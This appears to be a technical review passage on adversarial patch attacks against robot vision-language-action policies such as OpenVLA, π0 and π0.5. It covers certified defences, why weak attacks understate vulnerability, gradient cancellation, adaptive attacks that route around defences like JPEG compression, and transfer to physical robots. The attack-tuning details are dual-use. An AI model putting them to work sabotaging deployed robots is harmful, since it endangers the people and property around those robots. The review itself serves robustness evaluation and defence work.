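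Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to get such a proof for a large neural network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier around any existing image classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, labels each copy with the original classifier, and returns the most common label.

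An attacker who changes the image slightly shifts the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds overlap a lot, so most of the votes have to stay the same. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The label can't change as long as the size of the attacker's change is below

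R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The size of the change is its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value.

If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, then R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. With two labels, Cohen and colleagues show that after a change of size d, the worst possible base classifier would give the original label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. At d = 0.32 this is Φ(1.28 − 1.28), or 50%, so no attack that makes a smaller change can take away the original label's majority.

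A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If the attacker changes each of them by the full range, the L2 norm of the change is √3,072, or about 55, which is roughly 170 times the certified radius. To stay within the radius of 0.32, the attacker could change each value by only about 1.5 levels out of 255, which nobody would notice. Raising σ doesn't help much. With pA still at 0.9, a radius of 55 would need noise with a standard deviation of about 43, and because pixel values only run from 0 to 1, that much noise would completely obscure the image.

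An ordinary printed patch is therefore outside the set of perturbations that an L2 certificate of this size covers, so the certificate doesn't show whether the patch would work.

A better proof from the same information wouldn't close the gap. Cohen and colleagues prove that if we know only the two probabilities about the base classifier, we can't certify a larger set, because any change bigger than R would fool some classifier with the same probabilities. A certificate for patches has to use different information, such as the patch being confined to a small area.

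The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network run without the noise and the voting. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples, which leaves a small, chosen probability that the certificate is wrong.

On the ImageNet photograph dataset, a smoothed classifier was provably correct for 49% of images against any change of size 0.5, so the strongest attack of that size could cause errors on at most 51%. Accuracy without an attack was 67%. For changes of size 3.0, the certified figure was 12% and accuracy without an attack was 44%. Guarantees against larger changes cover fewer images and come with lower accuracy when there is no attack.

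### From one image to a whole rollout

A robot policy makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and an evaluator could try to certify each one separately. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is often not enough, because if the guarantee fails at even one step, the policy may reach a state the evaluator never considered, and the guarantee for the whole episode is lost. Yet many of these failures don't affect the outcome. In the video game Pong, for instance, a wrong move while the ball is far away may not change the score.

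An attacker can also adapt. They can watch how the policy reacts to the noise at one step and use this to choose the next change. The attacker's changes then depend on the earlier noise, which breaks an assumption in Cohen and colleagues' proof. Kumar and colleagues prove a new version that allows for such an attacker. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability p without an attack, its success rate under attack is at least

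Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

B is the L2 norm of all the attacker's changes over the episode, and the attacker can spread those changes out or save them for the critical moments. If p is 95% and B equals σ, the success rate can't fall below 74%, so no attack within the budget can make the policy fail more than 26% of the time. If B is three times σ, the guaranteed success rate is only about 9%.

The formula also applies to targeted attacks. If the smoothed policy performs the attacker's chosen action by accident in 1% of episodes, an attacker with B equal to σ can raise this to at most about 9%.

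The budget for a whole episode is a serious restriction for robots. The amount a patch uses grows with the square root of the number of images it appears in, so a patch that stays in view for 400 images uses 20 times as much as it does in one. The full-contrast patch of 32 by 32 pixels would need a B of about 1,100 over those 400 images. Kumar and colleagues found that their guarantees did not scale to a full game of Pong, so their main Pong experiment ends after one point, typically about 100 steps.

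Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed policies on two video games and two simple control problems, using 10,000 episodes to estimate each guarantee. In Pong and in a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed performance of the smoothed policy was higher than the measured performance of an ordinary policy under attack. When they attacked the smoothed policies, those policies performed far better than guaranteed. The true worst case could have been anywhere between the guarantee and the measured performance under attack, so they couldn't tell whether the certificates were too cautious or the attack too weak.

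*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) takes a related approach. It gives the attacker a fresh budget at every step, which is closer to a patch that stays on the table. It calculates how large a change has to be in each state before it could alter the policy's choice of action, and a guaranteed minimum for the total reward over an episode. The paper tests nine training methods in two Atari games, a driving simulation and the pole-balancing task. When the same policies were attacked, the measured rewards often came close to the guaranteed minimum, so in those cases the two bounds left little uncertainty about the worst-case reward. But the method is for policies that pick from a short list of actions by estimating the value of each one, and most VLAs don't work like that.

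### Certificates for VLAs

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a robot's commands as labels. If a service robot can only choose from commands such as "open gripper" or "move base forward", the smoothed policy can choose by a vote over noisy copies of the image, and Cohen and colleagues' proof applies to each decision. This is less practical for OpenVLA, whose actions consist of seven numbers with 256 bins each. That makes about 7 × 10^16 possible actions, so noisy copies of an image may rarely produce exactly the same one.

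Smoothing is also slow. Seferis and colleagues cite an estimate that each certificate needs at least 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies. At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions a second, processing 10,000 copies one at a time would take nearly half an hour for one small movement. Seferis and colleagues argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough with little loss. Their experiments test vision-language models against altered images and include no robot rollouts, so they don't show whether a certified arm could finish a task.

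A newer method, from *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), relies on patches being small. It covers parts of the image with blank squares, or masks, arranged so that any patch up to a certain size falls completely under at least one of them. For example, masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, are enough for any patch up to 38 by 38 pixels. The proof doesn't depend on what the attacker prints on the patch, so high contrast is no longer a problem.

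The policy doesn't know where the patch is, or whether there is one, so the method checks its predictions against each other:

1. Put one mask on the image and let the policy predict a chunk of actions.
2. Keep that mask in place, add a second mask, and predict again. Repeat this for every position of the second mask.
3. If all these predictions are close enough to the first one, carry out the first one and mark the decision as certified.
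4. Otherwise, start again with the first mask somewhere else. If no position works, use the best prediction available and mark the decision as uncertified.

One of the second masks must have hidden the whole patch, so the executed actions are close to what the policy would have predicted from a masked image without the patch. With 64 masks, a single decision could take more than 4,000 predictions, although the method stops checking a position as soon as one comparison fails. A rollout counts as certified only if every decision in it passes.

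Lu and colleagues set the tolerance for "close enough" using rollouts without an attack. In their main experiments, they chose it so that up to half of these rollouts could fail the check. A looser tolerance would certify more rollouts but also let the executed actions differ more from the patch-free ones.

Lu and colleagues tested the defence in LIBERO against patches and against adversarial textures on objects. The table gives averages over the four suites. "Succeeded" is the share of attacked rollouts in which the defended policy completed the task, and "certified" is the share in which it also passed every check.

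| Policy | Patch: succeeded | Patch: certified | Texture: succeeded | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (fine-tuned on masked images) | 94.00% | 82.50% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% | 78.00% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.50% | 61.75% | 84.00% | 62.50% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.50% | 94.50% | 88.50% |

The theorem covers only the actions in a rollout that has passed the check, and the check uses the images that the robot sees during that rollout. The same task might not pass with a different patch on the table. An attacker could try to design a patch that makes the masked predictions disagree, which would push the policy into uncertified decisions. The certified share for OpenVLA-OFT does change with the attack, from 94% under patches to 76.75% under textures. The 94% therefore doesn't prove that OpenVLA-OFT would fail at most 6% of the time under every possible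 patch. To get an upper bound on S, Lu and colleagues would have to prove that a scenario passes under every permitted patch, including in the states that the robot reaches only because of the patch.

The theorem guarantees consistent actions, but these may not complete the task. To guarantee success, Lu and colleagues also assume that the task succeeds whenever all the actions stay within the tolerance. They state this assumption explicitly but don't prove that real tasks meet it. It could fail where precision matters, for example if a small difference in the gripper's position determines whether the gripper catches the rim of a bowl.

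π0.5 ran on a real robot arm for ten trials in each condition. It succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with one, and six times with a patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified.

### Are certificates too narrow to matter?

The usual objection is that certificates cover attacks that nobody would carry out. Someone who wants to sabotage a robot can use a bright sticker and has no reason to keep the L2 norm of the change below 0.32. Carlini and colleagues, who have broken many defences, call threat models based on such norms "highly limited" and agree that these models don't match real threats very well.

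They still defend studying small changes, because a precise limit on the size of a change makes a claim of robustness testable, and a policy that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That is a good reason to do the research, but passing such a test gives a robot's owner little reassurance, because it doesn't imply robustness to larger changes.

CertVLA is a better answer because it deals with objects that an attacker could print. Its guarantee for a certified rollout doesn't depend on how the attacker made the patch, so it will still hold if somebody invents a better attack, unlike the results for the image defences that Uesato and colleagues retested. CertVLA could be useful even without an upper bound on S, because the owner could program the robot to stop whenever a decision fails the check. An attacker could still interrupt the work, but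 within the threat model they couldn't make the arm carry out an action far from the one the policy would predict without the patch.

These guarantees cover only a narrow set of attacks. The attacker gets one connected region in each camera image, and it has to fit inside the certified square. At OpenVLA's resolution, a 38-pixel square is about 3% of the picture, the smallest patch size that Wang and colleagues tried. Lu and colleagues found that both the success rate and the certified rate fell when they certified against larger patches. A sticker can also appear larger than the square when the wrist camera moves close to it. Neither CertVLA nor Seferis and colleagues' proposal has a tested guarantee for altered instructions, so their only upper bound on attack success when an attacker rewords the command is 100%.

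## How an attack can fail against a vulnerable policy

Few policies have a robustness certificate, so most evidence that a policy resists attacks consists of failed attacks. This evidence can be badly misleading, as it was for π0. A paper from October 2025 found π0 more robust than two other policies, but ten months later another paper reported that one small patch made π0 fail in nearly every task.

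### π0 under ordinary disturbances

For the earlier paper, *RobustVLA*, Guo and colleagues tested π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA on LIBERO under 17 disturbances:

- Five affected the robot's actions, for example random noise, a constant offset or sudden spikes in the movement commands.
- Six affected the camera image: noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotation and shifting.
- Three affected the surroundings: a push against the arm, extra objects and changing light.
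- Three affected the instruction: synonyms, rearranged sentences, and "adversarial prompts" with typos and irrelevant remarks.

Averaged over all 17, π0 succeeded in 62.6% of rollouts. Guo and colleagues report that this was 27.9 percentage points higher than OpenVLA and 5.1 points higher than π0-FAST. Since π0-FAST uses the same vision-language model but outputs actions as tokens, they took the smaller gap as a sign that π0's way of generating actions makes it more robust. They recommend π0 as a starting point for building robust policies.

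This comparison uses plain success rates, which favour a policy that was better to begin with. π0 succeeded in 96.0% of rollouts without a disturbance, while OpenVLA's developers reported an average of 76.5%, so about 20 points of the 27.9-point gap may have nothing to do with robustness. Relative to those starting rates, π0's success fell by about 35% and OpenVLA's by about 55%, so π0 is still ahead. π0's results also varied widely around its average. It succeeded in 94.3% of rollouts when the lighting changed, but in only 20.8% when about a tenth of the pixels were dead.

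Nobody searched for the disturbance that would hurt π0 most, and even the "adversarial prompts" were messy instructions. The 62.6% figure therefore does not show what a deliberate attack would do.

### π0 under a patch designed for it

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) call the reported robustness of flow-matching policies "largely illusory". They argue that earlier attacks overlooked the step-by-step process by which these policies turn random noise into movements. Their patch attack, also called DRIFT, targets this process.

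Tae and Lee attacked π0 and π0.5 without changing the policies' weights. They used white-box access to make each patch, then applied it as a universal patch in the wrist camera's image. They made each patch with images from the Spatial suite only and tested it on all four LIBERO suites, with 100 rollouts per suite. They ran the whole process with three random seeds, giving 1,200 attacked rollouts for each attack on each policy.

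For comparison, they tested a patch of random pixels and two existing attacks, UADA and EDPA. Wang and colleagues designed UADA, an untargeted attack on OpenVLA, to push the policy's final action as far as possible from the normal one. EDPA, from *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025), is meant to change the internal representation of the image that the policy's vision encoder produces. The table shows the relative ASR, averaged over the four suites, with the width of each square patch in brackets.

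| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 3.7% (32 pixels) | 6.5% (64 pixels) |
| UADA | 13.2% (32 pixels) | 30.5% (64 pixels) |
| EDPA | 25.3% (64 pixels) | 1.5% (64 pixels) |
| DRIFT | 99.8% (32 pixels) | 99.3% (64 pixels) |

On π0, EDPA used a 64-pixel patch, which covers about 8% of the wrist image, and DRIFT used a 32-pixel patch, which covers about 2%. EDPA did far worse despite having four times the patch area. Tae and Lee used the larger size for EDPA because EDPA was ineffective at 32 pixels. They also describe π0.5 as the more robust of the two policies, because DRIFT needed the 64-pixel patch to break it.

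On π0.5, EDPA had a lower ASR than a patch of random pixels. An evaluator who had run only EDPA would have reported an ASR of 1.5% for a policy that fails almost every time under another patch of the same size. The comparison with the random patch shows that EDPA is a weak attack on this policy. The evaluator would have had no warning of this from the results for π0, where EDPA was the better of the two older attacks.

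The measurements in the two papers are compatible. The random patch barely affected π0, which fits what Guo and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues also found that random patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about 21 percentage points and π0's by about 5. So π0 probably copes better than OpenVLA with clutter in the picture, but Tae and Lee showed that this doesn't protect it from a patch designed to break it.

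### Attacks that disturb the wrong thing

An attacker makes a patch by adjusting it to increase a number called the objective. Running full rollouts to test every small change would take too long, so the objective is usually a stand-in for task failure. EDPA's objective measures how much the vision encoder's output changes. If the part of the policy that generates actions makes little use of what changed, the objective can increase while the arm moves as before.

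Tae and Lee's results suggest that this happened with EDPA on π0.5. They measured how far each patch moved the policy's actions from those it produced for the same images without a patch, as a percentage of the largest possible change. The figure was 2.7% for random pixels, 2.1% for EDPA and 20.0% for DRIFT. A low ASR could also mean that the policy recovered from bad commands in the closed loop, but EDPA barely changed the actions, so there was little to recover from.

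The size of the change in the actions is only a rough guide to the damage. DRIFT changed π0's actions by 8.5% and had an ASR of 99.8%, while random pixels changed them by 3.6% and had an ASR of 3.7%. The damage probably depended on which part of the action changed. In five attacked episodes that Tae and Lee examined, the gripper closed within the first seven control steps, whereas it normally closed at around step 46, when it had reached the bowl. An arm with a closed gripper can't pick anything up, however well it moves, and averaging the change over all seven numbers in the action partly hides the change in the gripper.

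A more systematic demonstration comes from Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*. They attacked FastWAM, a world action model, meaning a policy that combines action generation with a learned model of how the scene will change. They made several patches with the same type of objective and the same amount of training, and varied only which of the policy's internal layers the patch was meant to disturb. FastWAM succeeded in 92.4% of rollouts without a patch. Its success rate under attack depended heavily on how they had chosen the layers:

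| How the layers were chosen | Success rate under attack |
|---|---|
| By their expected effect on the actions | 1.5% |
| By how much a short test attack could change them | 47.5% |
| Evenly spaced or at random | 18.5% to 86.5% |

An evaluator who happened to attack the wrong layers would have concluded that FastWAM was fairly robust. Choosing the layers that were easiest to disturb didn't prevent this mistake. Wu and colleagues conclude that disrupting a policy's representations is not the same as disrupting its actions.

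Wu and colleagues then used their method on two other world action models, LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy, which still succeeded in 87.2% and 89.2% of rollouts. They attribute this to resistance that depends on the architecture. That may be right, but a different target might work much better on those models too, as it did on FastWAM.

A low ASR is hard to interpret without checking whether the attack suited the policy. Xu and colleagues found that EDPA was less effective on π0 than on OpenVLA. They suggested that policies with several cameras have more information to use, and that π0's early training, which included wrist-camera images, may have stopped its vision encoder from relying too much on how a robot arm looks. These reasons may explain EDPA's poor results, but they are much less convincing as evidence that π0 is robust, since a patch in the wrist image alone has now broken it.

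### Gradients that cancel

An attack can also target the right part of the policy and still fail because its search goes badly. A white-box attacker who wants to disturb several stages of the policy's calculation at once usually adds up the gradients for all the stages. Suppose the gradient for one stage would make a pixel 3 units brighter and the gradient for another would make it 2 units darker. The sum makes the pixel 1 unit brighter, which is only a third of the change needed for the first stage and is in the wrong direction for the second.

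Tae and Lee found this kind of conflict in π0, which refines its actions in ten steps. A patch aimed only at the first step had an average ASR of 99.8%. The average fell to 77.5% when they aimed at the first three steps together, and was 79.7% with five. The results also varied more between seeds. On the Goal suite, the three-step attack averaged 59.4%, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points.

The policy and the limits on the patch were the same for both attacks. Every patch that the one-step attack could produce was also available to the three-step attack, but the three-step attack didn't find one as good. The difference in ASR therefore comes entirely from the search.

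To check their explanation, Tae and Lee compared the gradients for different steps. Those for the first and last steps pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35 (1 means identical directions and −1 means opposite ones). The sum of all ten gradients was only 45% as long as it would have been if they had all pointed the same way. After Tae and Lee adjusted the gradients to reduce this conflict, the ASR rose from 92% to 100% for three steps, from 77% to 100% for five, and from 14.9% to 30.9% for ten.

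Cancellation is probably only part of the explanation. With three steps, it shortened the sum by only 6%, yet the main experiment shows a drop of 22 points. The later steps are also poor targets individually. A patch aimed at any one of the last four steps had an ASR near zero, while a patch aimed at any one of the first six had an ASR of nearly 100%. An evaluator who attacked only the eighth step could have tested π0 thoroughly, with full access to its weights, and found almost no weakness.

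By 2018, researchers studying image classifiers had encountered a related problem, which they called gradient masking. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but an attack that relies on the gradient can't find them. Masking is a property of the model or its defence, whereas the conflict in π0 arises from how the attacker combines several objectives. Either can produce a low ASR on a vulnerable system.

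### A budget just below the threshold

Tae and Lee also limited how far each pixel of the patch could differ from a plain starting picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ASR on π0 never exceeded 8.2% with a limit of 0.05 or less, but it was 97% with a limit of 0.1.

These limits correspond to about 13 and 26 of the 255 brightness levels. An evaluator who stopped at 0.05 and assumed that damage grows in proportion to the budget would have expected an ASR of about 16% at 0.1. The budget at which the ASR jumps also depends on the type of patch, since a greyscale patch needed roughly twice the budget of a colour one.

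A policy's success rate can also drop sharply without an attacker. When Guo and colleagues added noise to π0's actions, its success rate was 52.4% with noise at 2.5% of the maximum and zero at 5%.

A low ASR at 0.05 may be accurate for an attacker who has to stay within that limit. But the limit is meant to make the patch inconspicuous, and someone who sticks a printed patch on a gripper can use the full range of colours. An evaluator can learn more by raising the budget until the attack works, even if that goes beyond the threat model. This locates the threshold and serves as a positive control, which confirms that the attack can succeed at all. If the ASR stays near zero at every budget, the attack may be faulty.

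### Short and unlucky searches

For UADA on π0.5, Tae and Lee report an ASR of 34.7 ± 46.2 on the Spatial suite. The first number is the average over three seeds, and the second is the standard deviation. Since no ASR can exceed 100%, very few combinations of three results have such a large spread. One seed at 100% and two at 2% would fit:

(100 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 34.7

The figures for the other three suites have the same pattern. Tae and Lee tested each patch on all four suites, so it looks as though one UADA patch made π0.5 fail almost everywhere and the other two had almost no effect. By the same arithmetic, the successful patch would have an average ASR of nearly 90%.

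An evaluator who had made only one of the three patches would have had a two-in-three chance of reporting an ASR of about 2%. The published average of 30.5% is also misleading, because it doesn't describe any of the patches. An attacker would use only the best patch, so its success rate is a more useful lower bound on the policy's vulnerability than the average.

The successful patch also weakens Tae and Lee's explanation of why older attacks fail. UADA's objective has no term for each refinement step, but their version calculates gradients back through all ten steps. If this objective couldn't exploit π0.5's weakness, it would be hard to explain why one of the three patches worked so well. The objective may be adequate and the search unreliable, in which case more attempts or a better search might have brought UADA's results much closer to DRIFT's.

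The EDPA result raises similar doubts. Tae and Lee wrote their own version of the attack and ran it for 500 iterations, while Xu and colleagues had used up to 50,000. Xu and colleagues also put a separate 50-pixel patch in each of π0's two camera views, whereas Tae and Lee used only the wrist view. In the original experiments, EDPA raised π0's average failure rate by 31.4 percentage points, a relative ASR of about 37%, compared with 25.3% for Tae and Lee's version. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the clean success rate was about 85% in the original experiments and about 95% in Tae and Lee's, but the full EDPA attack was probably stronger than the one in the table.

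Tae and Lee gave every attack the same number of iterations so that any difference in ASR would come from the objective. This is reasonable for comparing objectives, but it's a poor way to measure how vulnerable a policy is, because some attacks need a longer search than others. To measure vulnerability, an evaluator should run each attack until more computing time stops helping, and tune the attack separately for each policy.

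### Patches made for a different system

In another test, Tae and Lee made DRIFT patches for π0 and used them unchanged on π0.5. The average ASR was 0.4% with 32-pixel patches and 8.9% with 64-pixel patches, barely higher than the 6.5% for random pixels of the larger size. Patches made for π0.5 had an ASR of 24.7% on π0. Each policy fails almost every time under a patch made for it, so the low rates come from the mismatch between patch and policy. An evaluator who had only the π0 patches would be wrong to report that π0.5 resists the DRIFT method, even though it resisted those patches.

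Adding a defence can create the same mismatch. Tae and Lee compressed the camera images as JPEG files before the policy saw them. With strong enough compression, the ASR of their existing patches on π0 fell to 0–12% on three suites and 16–21% on the Long suite. The policy still worked with the defence in place, with clean success between 71% and 100%. They then made a new patch that took the compression into account. At a compression setting where the old patch had an ASR of 2%, the new one reached 28.7%.

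This is an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker designs it around the defence under test. The 2% shows how well the defence stops attackers who don't know about it, and the 28.7% is a better guide to attackers who do. Compression still seems to help, since 28.7% is far below the ASR with no defence, although another adaptive attack might succeed more often. *Detect and Suppress* (2026), which proposes a defence that acts on the policy's internal representations, cites an earlier finding that compression and blurring gave only limited protection against other patches.

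The strongest attack on an undefended policy may not be the strongest once a defence is in place. Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's vision encoder to give similar outputs with and without EDPA patches in the image. Before the retraining, EDPA made every rollout fail on all four suites, and UADA was slightly less effective. Afterwards, UADA caused more failures than EDPA on every suite:

| Failure rate after retraining | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
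|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA | 39.4% | 58.6% | 73.9% | 91.2% |
| UADA | 65.4% | 58.8% | 91.6% | 97.4% |

An evaluator who chose EDPA as the strongest earlier attack and tested nothing else on the Spatial suite would have underestimated the failure rate by 26 points.

Research on language models suggests that this problem may be common. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 defences and achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them, although most of the 12 had originally been reported to have ASRs near zero.

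### How far the DRIFT result reaches

The doubts about UADA and EDPA don't affect Tae and Lee's main finding, that DRIFT breaks both policies. An ASR of 99.8% on π0 over 1,200 rollouts is unlikely to be due to chance. They also argue that older attacks failed because they didn't account for the refinement process. This is less certain, since weak searches could explain some of the gap between those attacks and DRIFT.

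The finding also comes from a single preprint, which tested the public versions of π0 and π0.5 that developers had fine-tuned for LIBERO. All the rollouts took place in simulation. Tae and Lee call the patch a physically realisable sticker, but they pasted it digitally into the same place in every wrist image, so the tests don't show whether it would work when printed, under glare or from a different angle. The attacker also needs the policy's weights to make the patch.

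Later work has used DRIFT on policies other than π0, so it isn't a replication of the π0 result. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, used DRIFT as a baseline for their own patch attack. DRIFT lowered FastWAM's success rate from 95.5% to 40.75%, but a random patch also lowered it to 62.25%. LaWAM's success rate fell from 99% to 56% under DRIFT and to 92.25% under the random patch. DRIFT clearly had an effect on both policies, though a much smaller one than on π0. Their own attack was stronger on both, so by the reasoning above, DRIFT's results understate how vulnerable these policies are.

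*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes a defence that checks whether the camera's view of the robot agrees with the robot's own record of its position. In adaptive tests on OpenVLA with the Spatial suite, an attack's ASR fell to about the level of a random patch when it had to leave the robot's visual features mostly intact. A second attack, made with full knowledge of the detection method, also had difficulty evading it. These results are better evidence than a test with old patches, but they may have the problem that Tae and Lee found in π0. The gradients for making the task fail and for keeping the robot's features intact may partly cancel.

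## What a low rate says about other models and real robots

An attacker who can't access a policy may make a patch using a different model and hope it also works on the target. If the target is a physical robot, the attacker must also print the patch and put it in front of a real camera. The patch can lose its effect at either step, so a low attack success rate (ASR) may result from that loss rather than from the target's robustness.

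Suppose a team makes a patch to attack policy A in simulation, prints it, and tries it on a real robot that runs policy B. The robot fails no more often than usual. The patch may have no effect on policy B, or it might have worked if the printer hadn't dulled its colours. To find out, the team can paste the digital patch into policy B's simulated camera images and show the printed patch to a robot that runs policy A. If the pasted patch makes policy B fail, the problem probably lies in the printing or the camera. If the printed patch makes policy A fail but the pasted one doesn't affect policy B, the patch doesn't transfer between the models.

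### From one model to another

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed the UPA-RFAS attack to transfer between models. The attacker has full access to a source model, OpenVLA, but knows only the target's public name. The attacker makes one square patch that covers 5% of the image and uses it in every task. The table gives average success rates on the four LIBERO suites. Each of the other policies had 100 rollouts per suite.

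| Policy under attack | No patch | Patch made from simulated data | Patch made from real-robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (source) | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy for all suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The attackers made the patch in the last column, which the paper labels "physical", from recordings of real robots, but every rollout in the table took place in simulation.

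The patch that almost completely disables OpenVLA lowers π0's success rate from 92.0% to 86.0%, a relative ASR of 6.5%. *When Robots Obey the Patch* correctly presents this as the strongest result among the attacks it compares, but the older patches left π0's success rate between 88.5% and 92.0%. The comparison also doesn't include a random patch. Xu and colleagues found that random patches raised π0's failure rate by about 5 percentage points, so most of the 6-point fall could come from having something unfamiliar in the picture.

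The low rate is fairly good evidence that an attacker who has only OpenVLA and uses this method with a patch of this size would rarely stop π0. But it is very weak evidence about an attacker who has π0's weights, since Tae and Lee reached a relative ASR of 99.8% with them.

The result doesn't establish robustness even against attackers without access to the policy. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu and colleagues remade the UPA-RFAS patch using another source model, FastWAM, and put it on the table under the object the robot had to handle. π0's task success rate fell from 93.0% to 49.0%. A random patch in the same place lowered it to 76.25%, and their own patch lowered it to 24.25%. They used no information from π0 to make any of these patches.

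The two experiments differed in several ways. FastWAM, like π0, starts from random noise and refines it into actions, so it may be a better stand-in for π0 than OpenVLA. The patch was a 25 cm square in the simulated scene, visible to both cameras. π0's success rate depended heavily on the patch's position. When Liu and colleagues moved their own patch away from the object, π0 succeeded in 50.0% of rollouts with the patch in the centre of the table, and in 72.75% and 77.0% with it towards the two lower corners. Lu, Yu and colleagues had kept their patches clear of the objects, which may have made the attack look weaker than it could be.

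A patch doesn't always become less effective on a new model. One patch left π0 with a success rate of 24.25%, compared with 35.25% for FastWAM, the model it was made on. Tae and Lee's DRIFT patches hardly transferred from π0 to π0.5, but a DRIFT patch made on FastWAM cut π0's success rate to 34.75%. A failed transfer from one source model therefore doesn't reliably predict whether patches made on another will transfer.

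Lu, Yu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect some transfer. Let Δz be the change that a patch causes in the source model's visual features, and Δg the change in the target's. If the target's features are roughly a linear function of the source's, given by a matrix A, then

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A)·‖Δz‖ − ε

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction, and ε limits how much the part that A doesn't explain can change. If σ_min(A) isn't too small, a patch that greatly disturbs the source must also disturb the target. In the paper, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features.

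The inequality's bound becomes useless if A shrinks some directions almost to nothing. This may happen to directions the two models don't share, and the researchers interpret their measurements as showing that the models share only a few dimensions. A change in the features also doesn't have to change the robot's actions. The reasoning fits the strong transfer to OpenVLA-OFT, which is built on OpenVLA, better than it fits the weak transfer to π0.

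Transfer rates also depend on the perturbation budget. A patch made from real-robot data left the separate OpenVLA-OFT policies with a task success rate of 79.75% when it covered 3% of the image and 20.75% when it covered 10%. Wang and colleagues tried patches made on OpenVLA against LLaRA, which has a different set of simulated tasks. Their UADA patches raised the failure rate by about 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the difficulty level and the data used to make the patch. They pasted every patch in the top-left corner of the image and report no random patch for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of this modest effect reflects LLaRA's robustness, the patch's position or the visual clutter that any patch would add.

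Some attackers can optimise a patch on the target policy itself without access to its weights, so a low transfer rate gives no reassurance about them. DURA, the attack by Han and colleagues, can work from the target policy's outputs alone, and someone who buys the same robot might be able to query it for weeks.

### Three tests on real robots

Wang and colleagues printed a UADA patch and, without adapting it to the robot, tested it on an industrial arm with one fixed webcam. In 100 trials of tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright, the patch worked just over 43% of the time, compared with up to 100% in simulation.

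The gap between 100% in simulation and 43% on the real robot doesn't cleanly measure how much less effective the patch was on hardware. According to the supplement by Wang and colleagues, the 43% covers only tasks that the policy could do without a patch, while the simulated rate counts every failure. The tasks and the scene also differed. There is also no hardware result for an unoptimised patch, so some of the 43% may be due to clutter or to the policy's ordinary unreliability.

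Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different group from the previous study's Wang and colleagues, report a stronger result in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their attacker sees only the beginning of a run, typically 10 to 40 camera frames, and must make one fixed patch from it. The attacker still needs some information from inside the model, such as which parts of the image it attends to.

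For the hardware test, they mounted a printed 18 cm square on a rigid support, facing an overhead camera, with OpenVLA controlling the arm. They ran 50 trials per task with the patch and 50 without:

| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch | Relative ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the ranch bottle into the pot | 72% | 12% | 83% |
| Move the tiger from the red bowl to the grey bowl | 58% | 8% | 86% |

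The failure rates with the patch, 88% and 92%, are higher than the 81% average in the simulated tests with a 30-frame preview. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the attack became stronger on the robot, but it clearly still worked there. Drops in success this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 50 trials. The main weakness is again the lack of a control test with a plain board of the same size. Without one, we can't tell how much of the drop the printed pattern caused.

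Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, attacked two policies with a textured sphere with a radius of 3 cm. They optimised the texture in simulation on π0 and on RDT, a diffusion policy with 1.2 billion parameters, using only the policies' outputs. They then printed the sphere and put it near a two-armed Aloha robot that ran the same two models, so they tested transfer only from simulation to hardware. π0's average success rate over five tasks fell from 60.2% to 28.4%, and RDT's fell from 43.2% to 17.6%. They don't report the number of hardware trials or a test with a plain sphere.

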